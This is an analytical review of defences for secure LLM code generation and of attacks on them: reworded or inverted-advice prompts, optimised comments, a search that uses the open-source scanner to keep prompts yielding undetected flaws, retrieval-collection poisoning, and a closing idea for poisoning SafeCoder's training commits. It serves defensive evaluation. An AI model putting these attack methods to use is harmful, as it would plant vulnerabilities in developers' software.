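Meta tested CodeShield on 50 hand-labelled completions per language. Of its alarms, 96% were correct (precision), and it flagged 79% of the insecure code (recall). A scanner with this recall can't guarantee that unsafe code never gets through, although Chennabasappa and colleagues write that it never does in their example. They acknowledge that CodeShield may miss flaws that depend on context.

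The closest thing to an outside test comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues, who tested ICD, an insecure-code detector from Meta. They cite the same Meta report for ICD that Chennabasappa and colleagues cite for CodeShield's evaluation, but it isn't clear whether the two tools use the same rules. On 142 Python programs that the researchers had labelled by hand, ICD had 68% recall but only 53% precision, and CodeQL scored 33% on both. The researchers were making the case for their own judge model, and many of the tasks were unusual. Still, with precision this low, agents that rewrite whatever a scanner rejects might spend nearly half their corrections on code that had no flaw.

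### What gets past the scanner during an attack

If a model writes $N$ programs with a vulnerability rate $v$, and a scanner has recall $r$, the number of insecure programs that pass is

$$N\,v\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 20% are insecure, and an attack raises this to 60%. Suppose also that the scanner wrongly rejects 1% of the secure programs. These three percentages are invented, but the first two recall values were measured for CodeShield and ICD.

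| Insecure programs written | Scanner's recall | Insecure programs that pass | Insecure share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 42 | 5% |
| 600 | 79% | 126 | 24% |
| 200 | 68% | 64 | 7% |
| 600 | 68% | 192 | 33% |
| 600 | 30% | 420 | 51% |

If the scanner has 79% recall, the attack triples the number of insecure programs that pass it, from 42 to 126. The scanner still helps, because 126 is fewer than the 200 the developer would receive with no attack and no scanner. But the attack also reduces the number of secure programs, so the insecure share of accepted code rises almost fivefold.

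That share matters when an agent replaces every program the scanner rejects. If the replacements are as likely to be insecure as the originals, and the agent keeps trying until it has 1,000 accepted programs, about 241 of them will be insecure, compared with 200 without an attack or a scanner. An agent that understands the scanner's warning should do better, but it might learn to rewrite the flaw in a form that the scanner's rules don't cover.

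The last row shows what could happen if the attacker chooses flaws that the scanner tends to miss. Adversarial text can't make a static analyser skip a rule, but it can steer the model towards insecure code that no rule covers. The scanner's recall on a model's ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to its recall during an attack. CodeShield is open source, so an attacker can add its result to the score of an automated search like INSEC's and keep only text that leads the model to write insecure code the scanner doesn't flag.

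## Tests of defended models under reworded prompts

Researchers have tested most of these defences only on clear prompts with nothing misleading in them. In January 2026, Tessa and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published an audit that repeats such tests with reworded prompts. It covers SVEN (a learned prefix), SafeCoder (fine-tuning on vulnerable and repaired code) and PromSec (a loop that rewrites the prompt after a static analyser finds flaws).

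The paper's tables don't support the abstract's claim that the share of programs that are both secure and functional falls to between 3% and 17% under attack. Most programs already failed with the original prompts, and the figures behind that range seem to leave out the tests of whether the code works. Rewording the prompts made the results somewhat worse, but by much less than the abstract implies.

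### How the prompts changed

The attacker in the audit has only black-box access. For each task and type of attack, GPT-4o wrote one reworded prompt. Two types of rewording were used on all three methods:

- **Inverted advice.** GPT-4o thinks of comments that would help a programmer avoid the flaw, then turns them into their opposite. A comment about validating input becomes one about switching validation off.
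- **Student questions.** GPT-4o replaces the comment with an informal question from a beginner.

SVEN and SafeCoder complete unfinished code, so Tessa and colleagues also removed all but one of the comments, and in another test turned the remaining comment into a short question. PromSec repairs complete but vulnerable programs. To test it, the team added false claims that the code was safe, comments about its flaws, examples of inputs and outputs, or up to 200 lines of dead code, which never affects what the program does.

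The paper presents the student questions as phrasing that a developer might use by accident, but its instructions to GPT-4o were to request behaviour that would lead to the flaw. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*, a short follow-up paper. The original comment asks for a command that looks up a user's details, and the student asks how to run a shell command for this using a value from a web request. *Position* calls the two prompts equivalent, but putting a user's input into a shell command is how command injection usually arises.

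### Results on each method's own test

In the first part of the audit, Tessa and colleagues measured security the same way the original researchers had. The table gives the share of programs that the analyser classified as secure. SVEN ran on CodeGen-2.7B, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B, and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
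| Inverted advice | about 81% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Student question | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| One comment left, as a short question | about 92% | 86.4% | – |

Removing all but one comment, without turning it into a question, cost SafeCoder 2.2 points.

For SVEN and SafeCoder, the largest drops came from inverted advice, which asks for insecure code. Neutral rewording caused drops of only two or three points. These results only weakly support the paper's claim that minor changes in phrasing can override the security training. They fit the simpler explanation that a model trained to write secure code will still sometimes follow an instruction to write insecure code.

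Both methods also kept much of their benefit. Even with inverted advice, the defended models did 14 to 21 points better than undefended models did on ordinary prompts in the original researchers' tests. The advantage under attack could be larger, since inverted advice would probably make an undefended model worse too. But Tessa and colleagues didn't test any undefended models, so their audit doesn't measure how much the defences help during an attack.

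When the researchers tested SVEN's insecure prefix with inverted advice, the share of secure programs rose from 35.2% to 46.3%, although both the prefix and the advice were meant to produce insecure code. They conclude that the prefixes are entangled with the model's ordinary behaviour and don't control security independently. This is plausible, since the rewording weakened both prefixes. The inverted comments may also have made the model more likely to include a protection by mentioning the one to leave out. One of GPT-4o's comments included a warning that skipping the check was a serious security risk.

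### Why PromSec's score rose

PromSec's security rate rose with every rewording, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. The highest rate came from adding 200 lines of unused functions (dead code). The audit tested dead code only on PromSec, so none of its results support its conclusion that dead code significantly degrades security.

Tessa and colleagues suggest that a more complicated program makes PromSec go through more rounds of repair, which gives it more chances to remove flaws. They don't report how many rounds it needed, so this remains a guess. They also warn that the scores may be misleading because they came from Bandit, the same analyser that determines when PromSec can stop repairing Python code. A high score may therefore mean only that PromSec continued until Bandit flagged nothing, which it can do by deleting the code that Bandit flags.

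One of the attacks may also have helped the defences. The paper describes it as adding hints that encourage insecure practices, but the instructions told GPT-4o to act as a security expert, find every vulnerability in the program and label it with its CWE number and an example of how to exploit it. Other defences give models similar advice. A repair system is unlikely to do worse with this information, and PromSec's security rate rose by six points.

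### Testing security and function together

The second part of the audit uses CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of weakness. Each task has unit tests that check whether the program works and whether it avoids that weakness. Tessa and colleagues expected ten answers to each of 67 completion tasks, 670 programs in total, and counted missing answers as failures.

They checked the programs with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o as a judge, and the unit tests. They also report a consensus rate, which is supposed to count only programs that pass all four checks. The table shows the unit-test results and the consensus rates.

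| | Unit tests, original prompt | Unit tests, inverted advice | Unit tests, student question | Consensus, original prompt | Consensus, inverted advice | Consensus, student question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The abstract's range of 3% to 17% comes from the consensus rates under attack. But the consensus rates were already between 7.0% and 15.5% with the original prompts, and inverted advice raised them for SVEN and PromSec. Only the student questions clearly lowered the rates, and only for SVEN and SafeCoder.

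The consensus rates also can't be the share of programs that pass all four checks, as the paper says they are. That share can't be higher than the share that passes the unit tests, which are one of the four checks, yet the consensus rate is higher in all nine cases. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rate is within 0.1 points of the share that GPT-4o alone rated secure, with every kind of prompt. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the unit tests. If so, the headline figures mostly reflect GPT-4o's security ratings, whether or not the code runs.

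The unit-test rates are a better guide, and they fall under attack. SVEN and PromSec lost more than three quarters of their successful programs with inverted advice. SafeCoder lost almost none with inverted advice but more than half with the student questions. These losses are small in percentage points because few programs passed with the original prompts. For SVEN, the share of expected programs that failed or were missing rose from 94.2% with the original prompts to 98.7% with inverted advice.

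The number of successful programs is also small. Out of 670 expected programs, SVEN's rates correspond to about 39 successes with the original prompts, 9 with inverted advice and 14 with the student questions. SafeCoder's correspond to about 20, 19 and 9. A model often gives similar answers to the same task, so SafeCoder's 20 successes with the original prompts could come from as few as two tasks. The figures show that these models rarely solve CodeSecEval tasks securely, but there are too few successes to estimate reliably how much each rewording matters.

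### Missing answers

SVEN and SafeCoder often returned nothing. Tessa and colleagues were right to include these cases in the secure-and-functional rate, because an empty answer is no use to a developer. But an empty answer also contains no vulnerability, so the next table separates missing answers from bad ones by dividing the results by the number of programs each method produced.

| Method and prompt | Expected programs produced | Secure and functional, of those produced | Secure according to CodeQL, of those produced |
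|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, original | 79.4% | 7.3% | 84% |
| SVEN, inverted advice | 63.0% | 2.1% | 97% |
| SVEN, student question | 55.5% | 3.8% | 89% |
| SafeCoder, original | 73.4% | 4.1% | 88% |
| SafeCoder, inverted advice | 77.8% | 3.6% | 92% |
| SafeCoder, student question | 45.7% | 2.8% | 82% |
| PromSec, original | 100% | 13.3% | 99% |
| PromSec, inverted advice | 100% | 3.1% | 99% |
| PromSec, student question | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

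Most of SafeCoder's apparent drop in security with the student questions comes from missing answers. The paper reports that the security rate according to CodeQL falls to 37.3%, and attributes this to a heavy reliance on familiar phrasing. But SafeCoder produced fewer than half of the expected programs in that test, and 82% of those were secure according to CodeQL, compared with 88% for the original prompts.

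Tessa and colleagues suggest that the models often refuse unfamiliar requests. This is unlikely for SVEN, because it is built on CodeGen, an early model that only continues text and was never trained to refuse. SVEN might stop after a question because there is no obvious code to continue. The researchers count refusals and empty answers together, so we can't tell from their figures which occurred.

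An attacker who wants to plant a vulnerability needs a program that runs. The unsuccessful programs either didn't run properly or ran but failed a unit test. For SVEN, the share of all programs that ran but failed a test was 35% with the original prompts, 37% with inverted advice and 38% with the student questions. For PromSec, this share fell from 27% to 26% with inverted advice and 19% with the student questions, while the share that didn't run properly rose from 60% to 71% and 76%. The share that ran but failed a test rose clearly only for SafeCoder, from 46% to 56% with the student questions. These groups measure vulnerability imperfectly, because some programs may run securely but give the wrong answer. Even so, the attacks on PromSec seem to have mainly produced more broken code, which a developer would notice much sooner than a vulnerability.

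### Why so few programs passed

The three case studies in the paper show different reasons for a failed test. One is a clear failure by PromSec, which had to write a function that reads data from a web request. Its code treated the request as a Python dictionary, so the program crashed on the first test. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all judged the code secure.

In another case, PromSec had to write a function that creates an RSA key. The input contained a comment about skipping strong encryption, but PromSec still generated a 2,048-bit key. It failed the test because it wrote the code as a script, without the function that the test calls. The repair is unusable, and it shows how a requirement can disappear when PromSec rewrites the prompt. But the unit tests don't measure whether PromSec ignores bad advice, as it did here.

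In the last case, the prompt asks for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with a version of Python's unsafe `pickle` module, but the test supplies a token in JSON. SVEN's program used `pickle` and failed because it couldn't decode the token. Tessa and colleagues blame incorrect logic in the program, but any program that loads the token as the prompt asks would fail this test. The original prompt also requests the insecure method, even without rewording.

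It's unclear how many CodeSecEval tasks have this kind of mismatch. If many do, that would help explain why the rates were so low with the original prompts. The age of the models must also contribute. Even without SVEN's prefix, CodeGen-2.7B solves only about one in seven ordinary HumanEval exercises on its first attempt, so it was unlikely to do well on tasks that also test security.

The audit concludes that the defences themselves systematically damage the code, but it doesn't show this because it doesn't compare the defended models with the same models without a defence.

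Better evidence comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), which compares defended models with their undefended versions. Dai, Xu and Tao found that many of the methods made the base model perform worse, and that they often removed vulnerable lines altogether or produced code unrelated to the task. This supports the audit's broader point that defences can look secure because their code doesn't work. However, they don't attribute these failures to adversarial prompts, so this is a problem with the defences in ordinary use.

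The follow-up paper by Tessa and colleagues cites a similar result from the CodeGuard+ benchmark, where SVEN's security rate was 71.9% but only 29.1% of its programs were both secure and functional. Even without an attack, SVEN seems to have raised CodeGen-2.7B's usual rate on that benchmark by only about three points.

### How far the analysers overestimate security

According to the audit's abstract, static analysers also overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. For SafeCoder, this compares the 64.8% of expected programs that CodeQL classified as secure with the 3.0% that passed the unit tests. But the unit tests also require the program to work, which CodeQL isn't designed to check. Much of the difference comes from broken code, not from vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed.

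Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared analysers with human judgments of security alone. Human reviewers judged 61% of 1,080 programs written by language models to be secure, while CodeQL classified 80% as secure, about 1.3 times as many. Semgrep, another analyser, classified 60% as secure but was often wrong about which ones. Only 65% of its results matched the human labels, compared with 61% for CodeQL. The audit used different programs, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that CodeQL's errors explain only a small part of the audit's much larger ratio.

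The abstract contains a similar mistake where it says that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs don't work. In the tables, these percentages are of all the expected programs, not just the ones an analyser judged secure.

Tessa and colleagues recommend combining several analysers and failing a program if any of them raises an alarm. This would catch more flaws, but each added tool would bring its own false alarms, making a secure program more likely to fail. GPT-4o was by far the strictest judge in the audit and rated only 10.1% of SafeCoder's expected programs secure. The researchers checked some of its decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it, although their own list of good practices includes measuring a judge's precision and recall before relying on it.

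### Failure or obedience

A model that follows an insecure comment has failed if an attacker planted the comment, but has followed instructions if the developer wrote it. The audit doesn't settle on one of these situations. Its attacker prompts a coding service directly, aiming to damage the provider's reputation by showing that its supposedly secure model writes insecure code. This attacker is also the user who requested the insecure code. The paper also mentions code editors and shared systems, where someone else could be the victim, but the experiments give the model only the altered prompt, with no indication of where the comment came from.

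SVEN and SafeCoder train a model to choose secure code when the prompt leaves the choice open, not to reject an explicit request for a flaw. Testing this under rewording requires prompts that ask for the same function in different ways without asking for a flaw. The audit's clearest examples of such prompts are in the tests that removed comments or shortened them to a neutral question, which caused only small drops. The joint tests used only inverted advice and student questions, and GPT-4o was instructed to steer both towards the flaw.

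The tests with inverted advice are still useful, because a company that lets a coding assistant read other people's files needs to know how the model reacts to insecure instructions. The drops of 8 and 13 points are a fair warning about how these two models react, but they don't show that the models fail to understand security.

### How certain the drops are

Tessa and colleagues ran each experiment with SVEN and SafeCoder once and give no confidence intervals. They argue that repeated runs would produce identical results, which is true only because they fixed the random seed. Both models generate code partly at random, so another seed would have produced different programs and a somewhat different security rate. SVEN's original evaluation repeated each experiment with ten seeds for this reason.

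The small number of tasks adds more uncertainty. SafeCoder's original security test has 60 tasks, so a complete change of behaviour on one task would move the average by 1.7 points. SafeCoder's drops of two to three points could therefore come from one or two tasks. SVEN's main test has 18 tasks, so one task can move the average by 5.6 points. A drop of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could depend on a few tasks where the new comment happened to work well.

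These problems could make the measured drops either too large or too small. The audit also tests the defences too leniently, because GPT-4o wrote each rewording once, without seeing how the defended model responded. A real attacker could search for the most effective version, as INSEC does. Nobody knows how much of INSEC's effect SafeCoder would prevent, and an eight-point drop from a single unoptimised comment is little help in estimating it.

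The joint tests also cover only Python, because CodeSecEval has no tests for other languages. Many of the memory errors in SVEN's training data occur mainly in C and C++, so the joint results leave out an important part of what SVEN was designed to prevent.

### A milder interpretation from the same researchers

The follow-up paper, published in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium in June 2026, reuses SafeCoder's result for the student questions. The audit described the fall from 89.0% to 86.3% as part of a significant lack of robustness. Tessa and colleagues now say it shows "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness", which is a much better description. They also present the result as a test of command injection alone, though the figures are identical to the audit's averages for SafeCoder.

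The paper reviews SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec, constrained decoding and HexaCoder, and identifies five problems with how researchers evaluate them:

- They mostly use clear, cooperative prompts.
- They measure security and function on different tasks.
- They rely too much on static analysers.
- They use different tasks and tools, so their results aren't comparable.
- They inherit wider problems of language-model research, such as test tasks that appear in the training data.

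The criticism of testing security and functionality separately has the strongest support, because several groups have found large gaps between the share of generated code that is secure and the share that is both secure and functional. The complaint about incompatible tests is also easy to verify. An 80% security rate for PromSec, measured with Bandit, can't be compared with an 80% rate for SVEN, measured with CodeQL on different tasks.

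Tessa and colleagues make a more theoretical argument about adversarial prompts. They write that security is a worst-case property, so a system that fails under attack isn't secure, however well it does on average. This is true of a system that must withstand a determined attacker. But a defence that halves the number of accidental flaws still helps a developer whom nobody is attacking, even if a hostile comment can defeat it. The two uses need different tests. The audit tries only one rewording per task and averages the results, so it doesn't measure the worst case either.

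The researchers also warn that results on small, old models may not apply to models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Their own audit has this limitation, since its newest model is from 2023. They propose that future testers state who the attacker is, change both the prompts and the surrounding code, and report how results vary between types of weakness. They also want decoding methods to track how untrusted data moves through a program.

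### Evidence from newer models

The audit seems to have received no published reply or independent replication. Other experiments cover parts of the same question, but none tests SVEN or SafeCoder on a model from 2026.

The audit lacks a comparison with an undefended model, but the red-team conversations from the PurpCode competition provide one. SafeCoder's training raised Qwen2.5-14B's share of secure responses to these conversations by 20 percentage points, so it still helped against red-team prompts, although refusals counted as secure.

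The October 2026 experiment by Munir and colleagues with insecure comments is larger, and its treatment of uncertainty is more careful. Each model completed 700 functions, and the researchers reported a confidence interval for each vulnerability rate, usually about three percentage points either side. None of the models had special security training, but three came in two versions, before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions' vulnerability rates were about 3 to 8 percentage points lower but still between 84% and 85%, so general instruction tuning is not enough to make a model ignore insecure comments.

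Munir and colleagues recommend training models to consider where an instruction came from, so that they treat a comment in someone else's file as information, not a command. This would address the ambiguity in the audit, because the model could follow a developer's instruction and ignore the same words in an imported file. But it works only if the coding assistant identifies who wrote each part of the prompt, and the assistants that Štorek and colleagues examined did not do this.

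Most newer methods for training models to write secure code don't attempt this. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, published a month after the audit, explicitly limits its security goal to non-adversarial prompts. This is a reasonable limit for a research project, and it makes clear what the scores measure. A company that wants to use such a model on code from strangers would still have to run its own tests with hostile comments.

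## Training-time and inference-time defences compared

A company that wants its coding assistant to write safer code can train the model, add defences at inference time, or do both. Only a few experiments compare these options on the same model, and almost none of them include an attacker. In the experiments without an attacker, neither kind of defence is consistently better, and the result often depends on how well the researchers set up the methods they compared with their own.

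### Training against repeated repair

ProSec trains a model to prefer repaired versions of its own insecure code. Xu and colleagues compared it with a loop that uses Phi3-mini without this training. A static analyser checks each program, and the model revises any that the analyser flags, up to a fixed number of times.

| | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|
| Phi3-mini, no defence | 40.8% |
| Loop, at most 3 revisions | 31.4% |
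| Loop, at most 5 revisions | 26.3% |
| Loop, at most 10 revisions | 19.4% |
| ProSec, no revisions | 25.0% |

They conclude that the loop needs up to five revisions to match ProSec, and that the delay would bother users of code completion. This holds for Phi3-mini, which is bad at repairs. The figures imply that each revision fixed only about 7% to 8% of the programs that still had a flaw. In the SOSecure tests, GPT-4 removed 38% to 57% of flagged flaws without any security advice, so a loop around a stronger model should need fewer revisions.

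The loop would also make fewer extra calls per request in everyday use than in this test. It makes them only when the analyser flags something, which happened for about 41% of the programs here. Ordinary tasks rarely lead to flagged code, so for most requests the loop would run one scan and stop.

The analyser in the loop seems to be the same one that scored the test. If so, the 19.4% of programs still insecure after ten revisions have flaws that the analyser detected but the model couldn't repair. A company could withhold those programs, but with a trained model alone it wouldn't know which programs were insecure.

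Xu and colleagues report no functional tests for the loop, so its repairs may have broken some programs. They also don't report results for a ProSec-trained model running inside the loop, although a company could easily combine the two.

### Retrieved advice against training

CodeGuarder adds security advice to the prompt. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, designed it for assistants that retrieve example code, but it also works without any examples:

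1. Before any requests arrive, a language model reads real vulnerabilities and their repairs. For each one it records what the code does, why it was vulnerable and how the repair works.
2. When a user makes a request, a language model splits it into small steps, such as reserving memory or copying a string.
3. A retriever finds two records for each step, choosing those whose code does something similar.
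4. CodeGuarder ranks the steps by how common the flaws in their records are in code written by language models. It adds the records for the top five steps to the prompt.

Splitting the request helped most. When the retriever searched with the whole request instead, the share of DeepSeek-V3's programs that were secure fell from 76.4% to 68.6%. Removing the ranking lowered that share only to 74.1%.

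The ranking also favours memory errors, because its weights come from a study that found mostly those. A null-pointer flaw gets a weight of 0.40, while SQL injection gets the default of 0.01. This may be one reason CodeGuarder prevented 89% of general memory errors but only 36% of SQL injections and 25% of missing permission checks.

Lin and colleagues compared CodeGuarder with two trained defences and with CoSec, which adjusts the model's token probabilities during code generation. The table shows the share of programs in C, C++ and Python that a static detector accepted as secure.

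| Method | Kind of defence | Mistral-7B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Trained prefix | 68.5% | 68.0% |
| SafeCoder | Trained weights | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| CoSec | Adjusted decoding | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| CodeGuarder | Retrieved advice | 79.4% | 77.1% |

CodeGuarder leads SafeCoder by 7 points on Mistral and 4 on CodeLlama, but it used a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, to write the security records and split up each request. The models with SVEN and SafeCoder had no input from a larger model. The comparison therefore shows that advice prepared by a large model can help a small one more than SafeCoder's training does.

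The comparison also measures only how closely each program resembles a reference solution, without testing whether the program works. CodeGuarder slightly raised the share of correct answers from four other models on ordinary programming exercises, but the CWEval test by Yu and colleagues showed that it can also reduce the share of working programs.

### Constrained decoding against training

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, compared more methods and tested the code for both security and function. They ran five open code models on tasks from CodeGuard+. The table shows how often the code was both secure and functional, with their own method, DeepGuard, in the last column.

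| Model | No defence | Security request | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 52.6% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 70.2% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 52.2% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
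| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.5% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| **Average** | 63.8% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 61.0% | 71.5% | 74.8% |

Constrained decoding beat SVEN on four of the five models, and by 4.5 points on average. Its constraints again matched the weakness each task tests, which gave it an advantage. A one-line request for secure code did about as well as SVEN on average, though it lowered the rate on two models. CoSec averaged 62.3%, slightly below the average with no defence.

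In Huang and colleagues' results for both DeepSeek models, the share of working programs that were secure was 7 to 8 points higher with constrained decoding than with DeepGuard. This contradicts their claim that DeepGuard had the highest share on all five models.

Huang and colleagues' low scores for SafeCoder are suspicious. Wang, Das and colleagues, who developed the task vectors, also used SafeCoder to train the two Qwen and two DeepSeek models, and tested them on CodeGuard+. The undefended models scored almost the same in both teams' tests, averaging 63% and 64%. With SafeCoder, the models averaged 75% in Wang's test but only 58% in Huang's, mainly because many more of their programs failed to work there.

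Constrained decoding averaged 73% on these four models, about 16 points above one team's version of SafeCoder and 2 points below the other's. Both teams were promoting their own method and had little reason to get the best results from a competing one. The two versions of SafeCoder differ by about 18 points, which makes it hard to rank training against decoding.

### A method that combines both

DeepGuard trains the model and changes how it picks tokens. A language model passes each token through successive layers, and the last layer's output determines the next token. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise vulnerable code from the output of each layer. In four of the five models they tested, the best classifier used a layer before the last, which suggests that some information about security fades by the final layer.

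DeepGuard therefore adds a small scoring network that reads a weighted mix of the last four layers and gives each token a security score between 0 and 1. The evidence only partly supports this choice of layers, because the best layer in those four models came well before the last four. Training on SVEN's 803 pairs of secure and vulnerable code pushes the secure version's average score above the vulnerable version's. Other parts of the loss train the model to write the secure version and keep its predictions close to the original model's.

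During training, DeepGuard also keeps a value $T_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The value rises when the token appears in secure programs and falls when it appears in vulnerable ones. When a request arrives, DeepGuard computes a bias for each token:

$$b_t=(1-\bar s_{\text{prompt}})\,\frac{T_t}{\max_u |T_u|}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the prompt's average security score. DeepGuard adds $b_t$ to the token's logit, the raw number from which the model calculates a probability. The token `format`, which often appears where a program pastes user input into a command, has a value of −1, and `subprocess`, the name of a Python module for running other programs, has a value of 0.75. If the prompt scores 0.4, their biases are −0.6 and 0.45. Compared with a token that has no bias, `format` becomes 45% less likely and `subprocess` 57% more likely.

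The bias doesn't change while the model writes, so it discourages `format` in a harmless log message as much as in an SQL query.

Most of DeepGuard's benefit seems to come from the bias it adds at inference time. On Seed-Coder-8B, the secure-and-functional rate was 61.8% with no defence, 61.5% with DeepGuard's trained weights alone and 80.7% with the bias added. Training still matters indirectly, because the bias depends on a trained scoring network. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that trains this network, the rate fell to 59.1%. They report these tests for only one model, so training may contribute more on others.

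The bias also damages ordinary programming. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval:

| Model | No defence | DeepGuard, bias off | DeepGuard, bias on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4% | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.8% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 77.4% | 79.6% | 72.1% |

Switching it on lowered every model's score by 5 to 8 points. Huang and colleagues point out that a company can turn it off when security matters less, but then someone has to decide which requests are safe without it.

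The bias adds little time to generation. DeepGuard took at most 11% longer than the undefended model to write 20 tokens, because it scores only the prompt, and only once. It therefore can't respond to a risk that first appears in the code the model is writing. Updating the bias every 64 tokens made generation 39% slower, and updating it after every token made generation take about 35 times as long.

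### Knowing a rule and applying it

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* showed that security defences look weaker when researchers require the same program to both work and be secure. Patir and colleagues applied this standard to trained and prompted defences on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Defence | CWEval: works | CWEval: secure and functional | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: secure and functional |
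|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Request for secure code | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |

The model wrote one program per task, so the small differences mean little. On CWEval's 119 tasks, two more programs passed when the prompt asked for secure code, and one fewer passed with SafeCoder. SafeCoder's result on BaxBench is more convincing. It produced 33 working and secure applications out of 392, while the base model produced 15. Much of that gain came from more applications working.

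PurpCode lost 13 of the base model's 49 successes on CWEval. Patir and colleagues write that it also did worse on BaxBench, but their table shows 18 successes for PurpCode and 15 for the base model. PurpCode's own paper reported a small gain on CWEval's Python tasks. The full benchmark covers five languages, while PurpCode's training on insecure code covers only Python, which may explain why the two CWEval results differ.

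GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a stronger model, benefited more from a simple request for secure code, which raised its secure-and-functional rate on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%. Self-criticism lowered the rate to 57.1% because the model broke programs while securing them. In one case, it replaced the required encryption mode with a better one, and the test could no longer decrypt the result.

Lack of knowledge about the rules of secure coding rarely explained the models' insecure code. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions based on 456 published rules. The base models and the two security-trained ones all averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. SafeCoder's scores were within one point of the base model's, so its training had barely changed the model's knowledge of the rules.

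Models often misapplied security rules they had learned. In one task, the SafeCoder model had to put a user's value into an HTTP header. Its code checked the value, as the rules require, but only for valid UTF-8. That allows line breaks, so an attacker could still insert extra header lines. Adding the relevant rules to the prompt didn't solve the problem either. It raised the share of working programs that were secure by 12.4 percentage points, but fewer programs worked, so the share of all programs that were both secure and working fell by 1.1 points.

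Running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent in Codex improved its CWEval results more than any training-time or inference-time defence did. On BaxBench, the same change raised the secure-and-functional rate only from 34.2% to 41.8%.

### Which defences have faced the same attack

No published experiment seems to have put a security-trained model and an inference-time defence through the same attack on the same base model. Researchers have mostly tested one kind or the other:

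| Attack | Training-time defences tested | Inference-time defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| INSEC's optimised comments | None | Security request, text filters |
| REDCODER's conversations | None | Guardrail |
| Conversations from the PurpCode competition | SafeCoder, ProSec, PurpCode | None |
| *XOXO*'s renamed variables | Training on examples of the attack | None |
| Vulnerable code in a retrieval collection | None | CodeGuarder |
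| Reworded prompts | SVEN, SafeCoder | PromSec, on a different model |

The last row comes closest to a comparison, but Tessa and colleagues ran PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the trained defences on weaker models. We therefore can't tell how much of any difference in their results is due to the defence rather than the model.

CodeGuarder's test with planted code is the most detailed test of retrieved advice. In one version, the attacker knew every request and for each one planted the five vulnerable functions most similar to it. In the other, the attacker didn't know the requests and planted vulnerable versions of common functions, equal to a tenth of the collection. The table shows the share of programs that the detector accepted as secure, averaged over four models and four languages.

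| Retrieval collection | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Poisoned, requests known | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Poisoned, requests unknown | 60.1% | 73.2% |

When the attacker knew the requests, CodeGuarder reduced the damage from about 10 points to 7. The defended models still did better with the poisoned collection than the undefended models with the clean one. The last row shows much less because that attack hardly worked even on undefended models. The abstract presents the 13-point difference as a 22% improvement under poisoning, but CodeGuarder improves results almost as much without an attack.

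The attacker could plant only example code, and CodeGuarder's security records stayed unaltered. An attacker who could alter those records might make the defence supply bad advice, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

Nobody has tested a SafeCoder or ProSec model on the same planted functions. Two other results, neither from a retrieval system, give conflicting evidence on whether training helps. SVEN ignored a vulnerable function above its task in one small test, but *XOXO*'s attack still worked after training on examples of it.

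### What an attacker can reach

An attacker can corrupt a trained defence by planting bad examples in its training data. SafeCoder's data would be a plausible target because it comes from public commits selected with CodeQL. An attacker could publish a commit that fixes a flaw CodeQL detects and adds one it doesn't. SafeCoder's training would then treat the new flaw as part of the secure version and make the model more likely to generate it.

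Rare weaknesses would be the easiest to target, because SafeCoder duplicates their few examples and could repeat a single bad pair many times. This is a deduction from how the method works, and nobody seems to have tried it. A careful person could also catch a planted commit by reading all 1,268 pairs. ProSec and PurpCode generate most of their training examples with language models, which makes it harder for an outsider to plant a commit, but their datasets are far too large for anyone to read in full.

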